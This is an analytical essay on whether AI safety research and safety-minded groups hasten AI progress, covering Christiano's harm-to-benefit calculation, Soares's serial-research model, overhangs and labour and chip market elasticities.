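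Some people accept that safety-minded founders made AI arrive sooner and think this was for the best. They argue that if nobody had scaled up language models until later, chips would have been much better by then, and progress would have been faster once it started. This is the overhang argument applied to whole companies. One objection is that the race after ChatGPT caused much of the recent investment in chips, so chips would have improved less without these companies. That makes the overhang smaller but doesn't remove it, since chips were improving quickly before 2022 for other reasons.

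### How much credit there is to share

People have credited major effects to Yudkowsky, DeepMind's founders, the inventors of the transformer, the team that scaled up GPT, the founders of Anthropic and many others. But the arrival date of advanced AI could have varied by only a limited amount, and all of these effects have to fit within that variation. The more such claims there are, the harder it is for all of them to be true.

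Suppose the date when AI reaches a given level has a standard deviation of three years across all the ways events since 2010 might have gone. The variance is the square of that, or nine. Suppose also that each founding or discovery was an independent event with an even chance of happening. An event that moves the date by *s* years on average contributes *s*²/4 to the variance. These contributions can't add up to more than nine, so the squares of the effects can't add up to more than 36. At most 36 events can have moved the date by a year each, or nine events by two years each, and even those limits assume that wars, interest rates, chip shortages and government policy added nothing to the variance.

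The same limit hardly affects smaller claims, since more than 97,000 people could each have moved the date by a week without exceeding it. So the arithmetic is a good reason to doubt that a long list of people each moved the date by years, but it is consistent with a great many researchers having moved it by days.

The limit applies to average effects, and individual counterfactual impacts can add up to more than the total. Suppose DeepMind brought AI forward by a year and needed both its founders and its first funder to do so. Removing either would have delayed AI by a year, so each has a counterfactual impact of one year, even though their combined impact is also one year. Companies' impacts can overlap in the same way. If OpenAI would not have existed without DeepMind, some of the impact that people credit to OpenAI is also DeepMind's. Each claim can be correct on its own, but adding them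 up to estimate how the safety community changed the pace of AI would count the same years twice.

The famous cases also reflect a selection effect. Writers tell the story of the introduction that led to DeepMind because DeepMind succeeded. Many other introductions, essays and start-ups of the same period led nowhere, and someone deciding what to do in 2010 could not have known which would matter. A person's expected influence is the average over all of these attempts, and it is much smaller than the influence of the famous cases.

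### Whether small groups still have this influence

The defender of recruiting in the 2026 discussion thinks influence of this kind has mostly faded. When Yudkowsky wrote about AGI in 2008, few people took it seriously, so he made up a large share of the conversation, and his audience was unusually talented. Now many researchers at the leading companies expect AGI, so one more believer changes much less. In the earlier example of people searching for an idea, the field has grown from 20 searchers to far more than 200.

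The critic answered that most researchers who now talk about AGI do so because it has become socially acceptable. In the critic's view, the people who speed up progress think for themselves about what comes next, write down a roadmap and often go on to build it. As evidence, the critic said that Anthropic's staff took recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI) more seriously than most researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that this helped the company catch up from far behind.

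That may well explain some of Anthropic's rise, but it is weaker evidence about the next few years. In its listing documents, Anthropic now tells investors about its plans to automate AI research, so taking the idea seriously no longer gives a small group much of an advantage. The critic's general point could still hold for whatever idea most of the field is ignoring, though nobody can identify that idea with much confidence.

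The critic also believes that Barnes now makes the mistake she once pointed out to Christiano, by underestimating how much METR speeds AI up. One small example comes from METR's early days, when it was called ARC Evals and tested whether GPT-4 could act on its own. OpenAI described the tests when it released the model in March 2023, and one commenter in a separate discussion suspected that this description inspired AutoGPT, an early program that let GPT-4 pursue goals without constant instructions. But many others were already building similar tools, so the commenter doubted that the description made more than a few weeks' difference. That estimate covers only one kind of software, and the effect on AI as a whole would have been smaller.

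Persuading influential people also doesn't give a group control over what they do. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, says the safety community convinced several of the most influential AI researchers that AGI is risky, but most of them still don't seem to think clearly about it. He finds it hard to imagine a coherent strategy behind SSI, the company Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI. If Ngo is right, small groups have had more influence over whether talented people work on AGI than over how safely they build it.

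Jurkovic expects small groups to matter again for a different reason. He thinks there will plausibly be days or weeks when a few people decide how history goes, mainly by finding ways for the leading American companies to slow down together and for the rest of the world to join them. A handful of people arguing for caution inside and outside the companies, or with a concrete plan ready, could then have immense influence. Competition between suppliers doesn't make these people replaceable the way it does engineers, because customers aren't paying anyone to arrange a slowdown.

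This is a forecast, and Jurkovic doesn't assume that these people will succeed. He gives more than a 20% chance to a sane global agreement on AI development, but more than a 50% chance to the companies racing ahead and starting a cycle of self-improving AI within three years.

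## The case that safety work speeds AI a little and is still worth doing

A group of people can slightly change when AI arrives. Christiano defended RLHF partly by claiming that others would have done the work anyway, but he also has an argument that doesn't need that claim. He accepts that safety work advances capabilities as a side effect, and he thinks researchers should prefer projects where this effect is small, other things being equal. But he doubts that the effect is large enough to be a major consideration in choosing a safety project. In 2023 he supported this view with a short calculation and argued that anyone who disagreed should also use numbers.

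### The calculation

Christiano's estimate has three quantities:

- **A** is the number of researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable disaster) as a share of all AI researchers. He puts it at 1% to 10%, depending on how broadly one defines the work.
- **B** is how much those researchers speed up capabilities, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. He guesses 10%, assuming that they ignore capabilities externalities when they choose projects.
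- **C** is the harm from getting capabilities a month sooner, divided by the benefit of getting safety research a month sooner. He guesses 10.

Suppose the world's AI researchers together produce one month of capabilities progress every month. If the safety researchers switched to capabilities, they would add A months of progress each month. Their safety work adds a fraction B of that, or A × B months. If A and B are both 10%, safety work adds 1% of a month, or about seven hours, of progress each month.

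Over the same month, the safety researchers also produce a month of safety research. If that research has a value of 1, a month of faster capabilities does harm of C, and A × B months of it do harm of A × B × C. Since the benefit is 1, this is also the ratio of harm to benefit:

harm ÷ benefit = A × B × C

The ratio is 0.01 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.01 if A is 1%, and 0.1 if A is 10%. On these numbers, the faster arrival of AI cancels between 1% and 10% of the good that safety research does.

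C is greater than 1 because, if AI arrives a month earlier, the world loses a month of safety research and also a month of everything else that would have reduced the risk, such as new laws or better security at AI companies. Setting C at 10 means that safety research is about a tenth of all useful preparation. Christiano thinks C used to be much lower, because the world was doing little to prepare, and he expected it to rise as more people responded to AI. If it has reached 30, the harm is 3% to 30% of the benefit.

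Uncertainty about A matters less than it seems, because C also depends on the size of the safety field. Suppose the field doubles in size and output while all other preparation stays the same. A rises from 1% to 2%. Safety research grows from one tenth of the world's preparation to two elevenths, so C falls from 10 to 5.5. The harm therefore rises only from 1% of the benefit to 1.1%. This ratio depends mostly on how much a typical safety researcher contributes to safety and to capabilities, so hiring more researchers like her barely changes it.

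Conjecture warns that if every alignment researcher dismissed her own speed-up as too small to matter, the speed-ups would quickly add up. That is a good objection to reasoning about one person at a time, but Christiano's calculation already covers the whole safety field.

### The disagreement over B

Christiano considers B the most interesting point of disagreement. His impression is that many people in the safety community would put it at about 1, meaning that safety researchers advance capabilities as much as they would if they were trying to. For alignment work they consider good, they often seem to put it closer to 10.

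If B is 1, the harm is 10% to 100% of the benefit, and Christiano agrees that the harm would be worth thinking about. If B is 10, the harm is 1 to 10 times the benefit. Capabilities externalities would then matter a lot when choosing projects, and much safety research would do more harm than good.

For B to be 10, safety researchers would have to advance capabilities ten times as fast by working on something else. That could happen if they had much better ideas about how to build AI than the people building it. One participant in the discussion argued that they do, because people worried about AI safety are unusually able to picture AGI and look for designs more interesting than "stack more layers". He gave RLHF as an example.

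Christiano replied that capabilities researchers also have plenty of clever ideas, and that most clever ideas from either group make little difference. He thinks the field has consistently put too much effort into such ideas and too little money into larger models, and that safety-minded people have sped AI up mainly by correcting that mistake sooner, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. But the people who trained GPT-3 were deliberately advancing capabilities, so their influence is weak evidence about the side effects of safety work. Someone who counts them as safety researchers will estimate a much higher B.

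Christiano also makes a correction that lowers the ratio for every value of B. The calculation treats safety research as only a tenth of what reduces the risk, but it implicitly treats capabilities research as the only thing that brings advanced AI closer. Better chips, experience with products and a growing supply of trained people also contribute. He estimates that research accounts for less than 30% of that progress. Multiplying by 0.3 reduces the original range to between 0.3% and 3%, and his own estimate is about 1%. The correction may be somewhat too large, because research results attract some of the money that pays for chips and products.

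Avoiding externalities also means giving up useful safety research. If researchers gave up 30% of their possible topics, and all topics were equally valuable, they would lose 30% of the benefit to avoid a harm worth at most 10% of it. Christiano expects the loss to be at least two to four times worse, because researchers would crowd into the remaining topics and get in each other's way. The top of his range can't apply to a cut this large, since four times 30% is more than the entire benefit, but if B is 10%, even a 30% loss is larger than the harm avoided. If B is 1 and A is 10%, the harm is as large as the whole benefit, and giving up the worst topics could be sensible.

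The calculation assumes that safety research makes AI safer. Christiano suspects that many critics don't believe this. If the critics are right, the research isn't worth doing even if B is zero, and the real disagreement is about whether the research works rather than about its externalities.

The calculation also doesn't justify speeding AI up on purpose. Some researchers want to build more capable models sooner to study their dangers sooner. Christiano is wary of this because it has a much larger externality and researchers could do most of the same work just as well when those models arrive. Conjecture says this kind of deliberate acceleration worries it most, so its view of ordinary safety research may be closer to Christiano's than their sharp exchange suggests.

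### The share of safety researchers in 2026

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research in September 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Another 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical safety work. The technical total has grown by about 21% a year and would reach roughly 760 by December 2026 at that rate.

The count covers people at organisations that the author could identify as working on AI safety. It misses academics who do similar research without using the label, and probably many people at the large companies, since it lists only 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic. It also contains smaller errors that inflate the total, such as listing Apart Research twice. One commenter who works on technical safety in academia expected the undercounting to outweigh the overcounting.

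The total number of AI researchers is harder to estimate. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (2026), from the Georgetown University research group CSET, notes that existing measures often group together many AI-related jobs with different skill requirements. If the safety field has 760 technical researchers, A is 1% with 76,000 AI researchers in total and 10% with 7,600. Which total is closer depends on whether one counts everyone who does machine learning research or only people whose work affects the best models.

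Conference papers provide a rough check. One project used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, though one of the three 2026 conferences is still to come. The project retrieved the full text of 954 of the 2026 safety papers and found that 150 had a verified link to an established safety organisation or funder. That is 16% of safety papers, or about 1.3% of all accepted papers. A is therefore about 8% on a broad definition and a little over 1% on a narrow one, very close to the range Christiano guessed.

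The number of papers is an imperfect measure of research effort. Frontier developers keep much of their capabilities research private, which makes safety's share look too large, but a lot of safety research appears only in blog posts and reports, which makes that share look too small.

The table uses these 2026 values of A, from 1.3% to 8.3%, to show the harm as a percentage of the benefit:

| B | C = 10 | C = 10, with the 30% correction | C = 30, with the 30% correction |
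|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3–8.3% | 0.4–2.5% | 1.2–7.5% |
| 1 | 13–83% | 4–25% | 12–75% |
| 10 | 130–830% | 40–250% | 120–750% |

The harm exceeds the benefit only when B is 10. But the figures are averages over the whole field, and a particular project can be far from the average.

### Interpretability, alignment training and evaluations

Christiano's own career shows how much B can vary. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI made him one of the 100 people who sped AI up most between 2017 and 2020, but not one of the top ten. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent over that period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. These guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

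They fit less well with his general estimate. If A and B are both 10%, the entire safety field speeds AI up by 1%, or by 0.3% after the correction. His own effect would then be about as large as the formula gives for the whole field. Some of his effect came from training language models, which wasn't safety work, but B for early RLHF was still probably much closer to 100% than to 10%.

Alignment training, such as RLHF, generally has the highest B of any kind of safety work. It makes up about 20% of the safety papers at the three conferences. Customers want models that do what they ask, although the size of RLHF's commercial effect is in dispute. People also tend to rate smarter answers more highly, so training on their ratings can reward ability along with good behaviour.

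Interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, is the largest branch of published safety research, with about 28% of the papers. Its B seems to be much lower. One safety researcher who debated this with Christiano couldn't name a time when interpretability had improved the accuracy of a leading model. Another participant expected this to change, and pointed to a 2022 language model design as an early sign that interpretability can inspire better ones. Christiano thinks the externality is often well above zero, particularly for work that reveals something important about how models function. If so, B will rise as interpretability succeeds. The research should become more valuable for safety too, so the ratio of harm to benefit need not get worse.

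This debate is partly about what counts as a capability. The researcher who defended interpretability wanted to count only general abilities, such as reasoning, planning and accurate prediction. Christiano pointed out that people also use the word for anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term. For example, work on honesty can make a model more truthful by teaching it more facts, by helping it judge how confident to be, or by getting it to report what it already believes. Only the first clearly increases general ability. But a model that confidently makes false statements is hard to sell, so all three could attract customers and investment.

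Researchers can measure the externality, at least for general abilities. Image classifiers that are more accurate on ordinary pictures also tend to be better at noticing unusual ones, which is useful for safety. A method that improves both along this trend is therefore hard to distinguish from capabilities research, while one that detects unusual images better than the classifier's accuracy would predict has improved safety specifically. Methods that beat the trend will also be necessary in the long run, because the trend implies that even a perfectly accurate classifier would score only about 88% on a standard measure of detection.

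Choosing the project with the least capabilities progress per unit of safety progress can be a mistake. Christiano would prefer a project that produces ten units of safety progress and one of capabilities to a project that produces one unit of safety progress and none of capabilities, where each unit takes similar labour. If a unit of capabilities progress does X times as much harm as a unit of safety progress does good, the first project is worth 10 − X units of safety progress and the second is worth 1, so the first is better as long as X is below 9.

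Evaluations, which test what models can do, speed AI up mainly by spreading information. Investors may learn that models are better than they thought, and developers may learn what to fix. Christiano discusses these effects in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), which he wrote at the request of the team that became METR. He makes a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing such information are five to ten times the harm from the acceleration. That would make the harm 10% to 20% of the benefit, at least ten times the 1% he estimated for safety research as a whole.

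He still strongly favours sharing it, because he thinks a realistic improvement in public understanding could reduce the risk by tens of per cent. Developers already have a good sense of what their models can do, so most of the new information goes to governments and other outsiders. The people most eager to scale AI up are already running short of chips, money and trained staff, so making more people excited has a diminishing effect. Both the benefit and the harm have probably shrunk since 2023, because AI's dangers are easier to see without special tests and investors need less persuading.

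Before funding work of this kind in 2023, Open Philanthropy asked 47 senior people working on AI risk whether doing so would be good or bad overall. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. The survey wasn't anonymous, and the person who ran it had a lot of influence over funding in the field, so some respondents may have kept their doubts to themselves, though eleven respondents did say their first reaction was to feel torn.

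### Getting some of the time back

Christiano also argues that part of any speed-up may be temporary. If developers make an easy improvement today, it can't speed them up later, when they would have had more money to spend on it. Closing an overhang early therefore makes AI advance faster now and more slowly afterwards.

Paul Christiano's main example in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* is the language model agent, a program that uses a model to work towards a goal in a series of steps. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models in 2023, and he worried that they were spending far less on agents. If so, a small investment could produce large gains, and someone would eventually make it. He guessed that bringing AI forward by one day through better agents would slow later progress by half a day, though he was sympathetic to estimates from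 zero to 0.9 days.

He also thinks an extra day will be worth more later than it is now. Once AI systems are powerful, researchers can study dangerous failures directly instead of guessing what they will look like, so he values a day then at about twice a day now. Governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. For policy, he thought a day in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

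If one year lost now gives back *r* years later, and a later year is worth *v* times as much as a year now, the trade breaks even when

*r* × *v* = 1

If the world later regains half of the lost year, later time has to be worth twice as much to make up for the loss, since 0.5 × 2 = 1. AI still arrives six months earlier overall, but the world has traded a year of less useful time for half a year of more useful time. If the world regains only a quarter of a year, later time has to be worth four times as much. If it regains nothing, no value of *v* is high enough.

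Only some kinds of progress can give time back. If everything advanced by one day, AI would arrive exactly one day earlier, so Christiano reasons that *r* has to average zero across all forms of progress. He expects it to be positive for software and for neglected areas that can expand quickly later. He expects it to be well below zero for more and better chips, so a day's progress in chips brings AI forward by more than a day. By late 2026 companies were investing heavily in agents, so an improvement to agents probably gives back less time now than it would have in 2023.

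In the discussion of Conjecture's post, one critic described a case in which closing an overhang would clearly be good. In this case, AGI is certain to arrive in ten years, and pressing a button makes five years of capabilities research happen at once. No capabilities research happens for the next five years, and then it continues as it would have without the button. AGI still arrives on the original date, but people have longer to study more advanced systems.

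Nobody can guarantee the five quiet years. A striking advance can use up easy improvements, but it can also attract investment and give researchers new ideas. If the overhang was the only thing holding AGI back, closing it leaves no later period to recover the lost time. The critic concluded that the benefit of closing overhangs is usually much smaller than the harm of getting AI sooner.

Christiano thinks that faster progress was probably good until around GPT-3 and probably bad afterwards, though less bad than it would be if speeding up now didn't also slow progress later. He suspects that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, the world might have reached its 2023 level of AI by about 2018. Progress would then have been slower, because developers would already have made the easy improvements and would have needed very expensive training runs to go further.

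### How exponential growth affects the argument

No time comes back under pure exponential growth, because a one-off gain, like the 10% discovery in the earlier example, brings every later milestone forward by the same fixed time. Suppose capability *Q* grows in proportion to its current level, so that d*Q*/d*t* = *kQ*. Starting from *Q*₀, AI reaches a milestone *M* after ln(*M*/*Q*₀)/*k* years. A discovery that raises capability by a fraction *g* changes this to

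ln(*M*/*Q*₀)/*k* − ln(1 + *g*)/*k*

The last term, which is the time saved, contains neither the milestone nor the date of the discovery.

Shah used this model against Conjecture's claim that small early gains have large effects later. Conjecture answered that if, for example, a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion for AI capabilities and that money grows by 20% a year, it adds far more than $2 billion to the total ten years later.

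Suppose the whole field spends $100 billion a year and also grows by 20%. An extra $2 billion puts the field 2% ahead, which is about 40 days of growth. After ten years the extra money has grown to $12.4 billion, but total spending has grown to $619 billion, so the lead is still 2%, or about 40 days. If the discovery came ten years later and attracted the same $2 billion, it would put the field only about six days ahead. Conjecture is right that the same sum matters more when it comes early, but that is because the field is smaller then, not because compounding lengthens the lead.

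The model is just as much a problem for Christiano's argument, because *r* is zero under pure exponential growth. His argument needs growth to slow after the early gain, which he expects because building chips and training people take time whatever researchers discover.

Suppose an improvement puts AI a year ahead of where it would have been, but half of the lead disappears every three years as the rest of the field makes the same easy improvements. A milestone that was three years away then arrives about seven months early rather than a full year early. If the improvement also brings in revenue that pays for more chips, the lead fades more slowly and could even grow.

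Christiano acknowledges that some people expect momentum of this kind, but says that theory and the previous decade of AI are both strong evidence against it. He doesn't work through that evidence. The estimate of half a day back for each day lost is therefore an informed guess, and the figure for a particular kind of research could easily be close to zero.

### Research that more people can't finish sooner

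Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He objects to comparing months of progress. He occasionally hears researchers defend a project by saying it advances alignment more than capabilities, but he thinks most such projects still do more harm than good, because some alignment research takes a long time no matter how many people work on it.

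He illustrates this with a simplified model in which solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that take 25 years each. Four people can work on these at the same time, but adding more people wouldn't speed them up, because each step within a problem depends on the one before.

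If AGI is 26 years away, this research finishes with a year to spare. But if a project completes all 900 person-years of the parallel research and brings AGI forward by two years, AGI arrives after 24 years, when the four long problems each need another year. Alignment then fails because of the project, even though the project did most of the alignment research.

Whether safety work could make AGI arrive two years sooner again depends on A and B. If both are 10%, the safety field speeds AI up by 1%, so AGI arrives after 25.7 years instead of 26, and the long problems still get finished. If A is 10% and B is 1, the speed-up is 10%, and AGI arrives after 23.6 years, about 16 months too soon to finish them. Christiano's correction reduces that speed-up to 3%, so AGI arrives after 25.2 years, which leaves just enough time.

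In Soares's model, the long problems can still be finished in time if up to a year is lost, but not if one more day is lost. Because nobody knows the real deadlines, the chance of finishing in time falls gradually as time is lost. If the long problems are equally likely to be finished at any time from ten years before AGI to ten years after it, bringing AGI forward by a month lowers that chance by about 0.4 percentage points, and bringing it forward by three months lowers it by about 1.3 points.

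The need for serial research also undermines the case for losing time now to get some back later. If a problem takes 25 years of work that must be done in sequence, extra researchers near the end can't speed it up. Later time is then worth no more than time now, so losing a year and regaining six months is a net loss of six months.

Soares draws on the history of science to argue that alignment contains such problems. He doubts that Einstein's general relativity or Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry could have happened without someone spending years rethinking the basic concepts. He argues that fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas and may need a new generation to replace those ideas. He thinks theoretical alignment research is mostly this kind of work, whereas many people can observe current models' behavior in parallel.

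For this reason he is more willing to accept theoretical research that also advances capabilities. He also thinks its results are less likely to spread, because most of the AI field is focused on other things. But he notes that if unusual research does affect capabilities, it could bring AGI much closer, since probably nobody else is about to make the same discovery. He advises both kinds of researcher to be careful about what they publish.

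Christiano disagrees with Soares's claim that alignment research is serial while capabilities research is parallel, and says Soares presents no real evidence or argument for it. This criticism is a little harsh, since the historical examples are some evidence that deep theoretical work takes time. But they don't show that making AI safe requires such work, and they show even less about capabilities research. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano acknowledges that progress on agents depends partly on serial time. Chip factories also take years to build. The more of these slow steps AGI requires, the harder it is for safety research to bring AGI forward by two years as a side effect.

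AI systems that do research could reduce the time needed for problems that require years of sequential thinking. If they reason ten times as fast as people, 25 years of that thinking might take two and a half. But they could also speed up capabilities research, and researchers would have to trust them with the most basic questions about how to make AI safe.

Soares's argument also depends on how far away AGI is. With or without a small speed-up, human researchers will not finish a 25-year problem if AGI is five years away, and they have plenty of time if it is fifty years away. The speed-up changes the outcome only if the longest problem they need to solve takes about as long as the time remaining.

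## How much of a withdrawn contribution the market replaces

Christiano's calculation counts everything that safety researchers add to capabilities as a net gain for the AI field. The real gain is smaller, because some of their work replaces work that other people would have done. Likewise, when anyone joins or leaves capabilities research, the field gains or loses less than that person's full contribution. How much of a gap others fill depends on how far buyers and sellers change their plans when the price changes. It does not depend on the size of demand, though supporters of replaceability usually cite the enormous demand for AI as the reason others will fill a gap.

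### When a researcher leaves

Suppose one capabilities researcher at a frontier developer quits the field. At the old rate of pay, employers now want one more researcher than they can find, so they raise pay. Higher pay draws some people in from other work and leads some employers to manage with fewer researchers. Pay stops rising once employers want only as many researchers as they can find.

Let *s* be the elasticity of supply and *d* the elasticity of demand, both written as positive numbers. If pay rises by a small fraction *x*, then *sNx* people enter the field and employers give up *dNx* posts. Together these have to make up for one researcher:

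*sNx* + *dNx* = 1, so *x* = 1/(*N*(*s* + *d*))

The newcomers replace *sNx*, or *s*/(*s* + *d*), of the person who left. The field shrinks by the posts that employers gave up:

fall in the number of researchers = *d*/(*s* + *d*)

The share of a withdrawn contribution that the market replaces does not depend on the size of the field, *N*. In a field twice as large, one departure raises pay by half as much, but twice as many people and employers respond to the rise.

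If *s* = 0.2 and *d* = 1, the field shrinks by 1/1.2, or 0.83 of a researcher, when one researcher leaves. An *s* of 0.2 means that a 10% pay rise brings in only 2% more researchers, which is plausible over a few months because experienced researchers take years to train. A *d* of 1 means that employers cut staff by about 1% when pay rises by 1%, as they must if they have a fixed sum to spend on salaries. If 5,000 researchers each earn $1 million a year, one departure raises pay by about $167, which attracts a sixth of a newcomer and eliminates five sixths of a post.

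These fractions are averages. A developer often replaces a researcher by hiring from a rival, and the rival then hires from someone else. The chain of vacancies ends when somebody enters from outside the field or an employer gives up looking. With these elasticities, five chains in six end with an employer giving up. When a developer fills its post within a week by hiring from a rival, the loss moves to the rival, though the developer may not notice it. The engineer in the earlier example is likewise less replaceable than she looked if the next candidate for her job was already working on AI elsewhere.

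Strong demand ensures replacement only if employers hardly care about the price. If they would pay almost anything to keep their teams at full strength, *d* is close to zero and pay rises until enough newcomers arrive. If they have huge but fixed budgets, *d* is about 1, and the amount replaced depends almost entirely on how many people could take up the work.

### When a buyer leaves

A developer that stops buying chips withdraws demand. The price falls, other buyers take more chips, and manufacturers make fewer. By the same reasoning, each chip the developer gives up reduces production by

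*s*/(*s* + *d*)

With *s* = 0.2 and *d* = 1, this is 0.17. For every 100 chips the developer gives up, manufacturers make 17 fewer and other buyers take the remaining 83. Scarcity makes a researcher hard to replace, but it reduces the effect of giving up chips, because manufacturers that can't easily change their output still make most of those chips and sell them to the developer's rivals.

In any one market the two fractions add up to one, as the table shows for several pairs of elasticities.

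| Supply elasticity *s* | Demand elasticity *d* | Fall in the total when a supplier withdraws one unit | Fall in the total when a buyer withdraws one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

A company that stops hiring researchers is also a buyer leaving a market. With the elasticities in the first row, five of every six researchers it lets go find work elsewhere in the field. So a researcher who quits AI altogether removes far more research than a company that dismisses her.

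The formulas describe small changes, but they work fairly well for large ones. If a developer that buys a fifth of the world's AI chips stops buying, and the elasticities stay at 0.2 and 1, the price falls by 17% and production by 3.7%. The remaining buyers end up with 20% more chips than before. If chipmakers have a waiting list and don't change their prices, production doesn't fall, because the next customers in line take everything the developer would have bought.

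How much the market replaces depends on the period considered. A chip already running in a data centre will exist whatever happens to demand, so *s* is zero and someone else can use all the capacity that a company gives up. Over several years, a lost customer reduces production more, because manufacturers base decisions about new factories partly on expected orders. The supply of researchers also becomes more elastic over that time, as students can choose a different subject and engineers can retrain, but this makes a researcher who leaves easier to replace.

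### From one researcher to a date

A researcher's effect on the date depends on how many others there are, how many of them would have replaced her, and how much research matters. The following numbers are an illustration and not an estimate. Suppose that

- 5,000 researchers do the work that advances the best models, and one leaves;
- the field replaces three quarters of her, so 25% of her work goes missing, as it would with *s* = 3 and *d* = 1;
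- research has diminishing returns of 0.5, meaning that 1% less research labour reduces research output by 0.5%;
- research accounts for 30% of AI progress, the upper end of Christiano's estimate.

The slowdown is then

(1/5,000) × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.00075%

A year has 525,600 minutes, so her absence delays AI by about four minutes a year. If she is 100 times as productive as the average researcher and nobody replaces any of her work, the slowdown is 0.3%, or about a day a year. Christiano guessed that his own effect between 2017 and 2020 was about the same size, though the field was much smaller then.

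The 30% may be too low. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given capability to a third of its previous level each year, while the computing used in training grows four- to fivefold. Better algorithms would then account for a little over 40% of the combined growth. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses assumptions that imply a share of between a half and two thirds. The 5,000 researchers may also not all matter equally, and the field may not replace three quarters of a person's contribution within a year.

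| Assumptions | Delay per year |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5,000 researchers, 25% not replaced, research 30% of progress | 4 minutes |
| The same, but 83% not replaced | 13 minutes |
| 1 of 1,000 researchers, 83% not replaced, research two thirds of progress | 2.4 hours |
| 1 of 5,000, as productive as 100 others, not replaced at all, research 30% of progress | 1.1 days |

The annual delay also shrinks as the field grows. If the number of researchers triples each year, one of 5,000 becomes one of 15,000 a year later, and the four minutes fall to about 80 seconds. The delays over an entire career add up to six minutes, or a little over a day and a half for the person who is as productive as 100 others.

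A six-minute delay is tiny, but it may still matter. By Barnett's estimate, even the first four minutes would mean nearly 700 lives lost. A small effect on the date can still be a large part of what one person does in a career. For most safety researchers, though, even a modest chance of improving safety would probably outweigh the effect of the delay.

### Who could take the work over

How many researchers could step in depends on which researcher has left. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the total staff of frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, which suggests that the field has little trouble finding people. But the estimates cover all employees, including salespeople and lawyers. Pay also explains only part of the growth, because many people became interested in AI during those years and would have applied at the old salaries. The growth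 therefore makes *s* look higher than it is.

The highest offers suggest a much less elastic supply. Meta's reported billion-dollar offer to one researcher couldn't create a second person with the same experience. If employers compete for a fixed group of people, more demand raises their pay but not their number, so *s* is close to zero. For capable software engineers, *s* could be 3 or more, because many of them could move into AI from other industries.

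Poaching a researcher from another AI company adds nobody to the field. It can still change the pace of AI if she does better work in her new job, perhaps because she has more chips there, but her old employer loses the work she would have done. What a company pays to hire her is therefore weak evidence of her effect on the field's pace.

The usual economic models can't settle how much the best researchers matter. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025), for example, models AI progress as the product of capital, the number of people in relevant occupations and a general productivity term. It acknowledges that people differ greatly in productivity but sets those differences aside. In such a model, a person as productive as 100 others counts as one worker, and her extra contribution becomes part of the productivity term, along with other unmeasured factors.

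### Limits on chips and power

The supply of AI chips is growing by a factor of 3.3 a year in the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, and by about 2.5 in Josh You's more recent figures. Supply can grow this fast and still be inelastic. If factories are already running at full capacity, one order more or less barely changes how many chips they make. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose 30% in early 2026, which suggests that supply was responding slowly to heavy demand.

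Data centres also need land, power and permission. Cunningham and colleagues, citing *The Economist*, report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over three years came to $85 billion, an average of less than $30 billion a year, while the industry's worldwide capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. Some of the developers have presumably built elsewhere. So far, local opposition seems to add costs that make supply less elastic, more than it limits the whole industry.

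Cunningham and colleagues also expect that power, capital or the size of the economy could limit future growth in computing. Any such limit would reduce the effect of one company's decision to buy fewer chips. If there is only enough electricity for a certain number of chips and one developer gives up its share, others use it and the total is unchanged. Withdrawing supply would have more effect. If the only engineer who knows how to bring a power plant into service a month early withdraws, the chips waiting for that power stand idle until someone else works it out.

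A business that cancels an AI subscription out of concern about the technology frees computing capacity, which the developer can use for other customers or for research. When capacity is short, the cancellation mostly reduces the developer's revenue, and it affects the amount of computing available only through later investment.

### What an extra researcher adds

The diminishing returns of 0.5 in the illustration represent several effects, including duplication. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, λ, because people who work at the same time often try the same ideas. Doubling research effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, so the rate doubles if λ is 1 but rises by only 41% if λ is 0.5.

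Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The computing power that a departing researcher frees for her colleagues is therefore valuable. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental computing are about equally important. If so, output grows with the square root of labour, and doubling output takes four times as many researchers.

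Developers' spending can be used to check this. A company that spends its research budget well should get the same benefit from its last dollar of salaries as from its last dollar of computing, because otherwise it could do better by moving money from one to the other. Cunningham and colleagues show that under this assumption an input's share of the budget equals its elasticity. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. So 1% fewer researchers would reduce research effort by about 0.33%, not 0.5%. If we also assume λ is 0.7, the loss of progress is 0.23%, and the four minutes in the illustration become less than two.

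Ideas also get harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found that steady progress takes more and more research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the long-run return to research in AI by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort:

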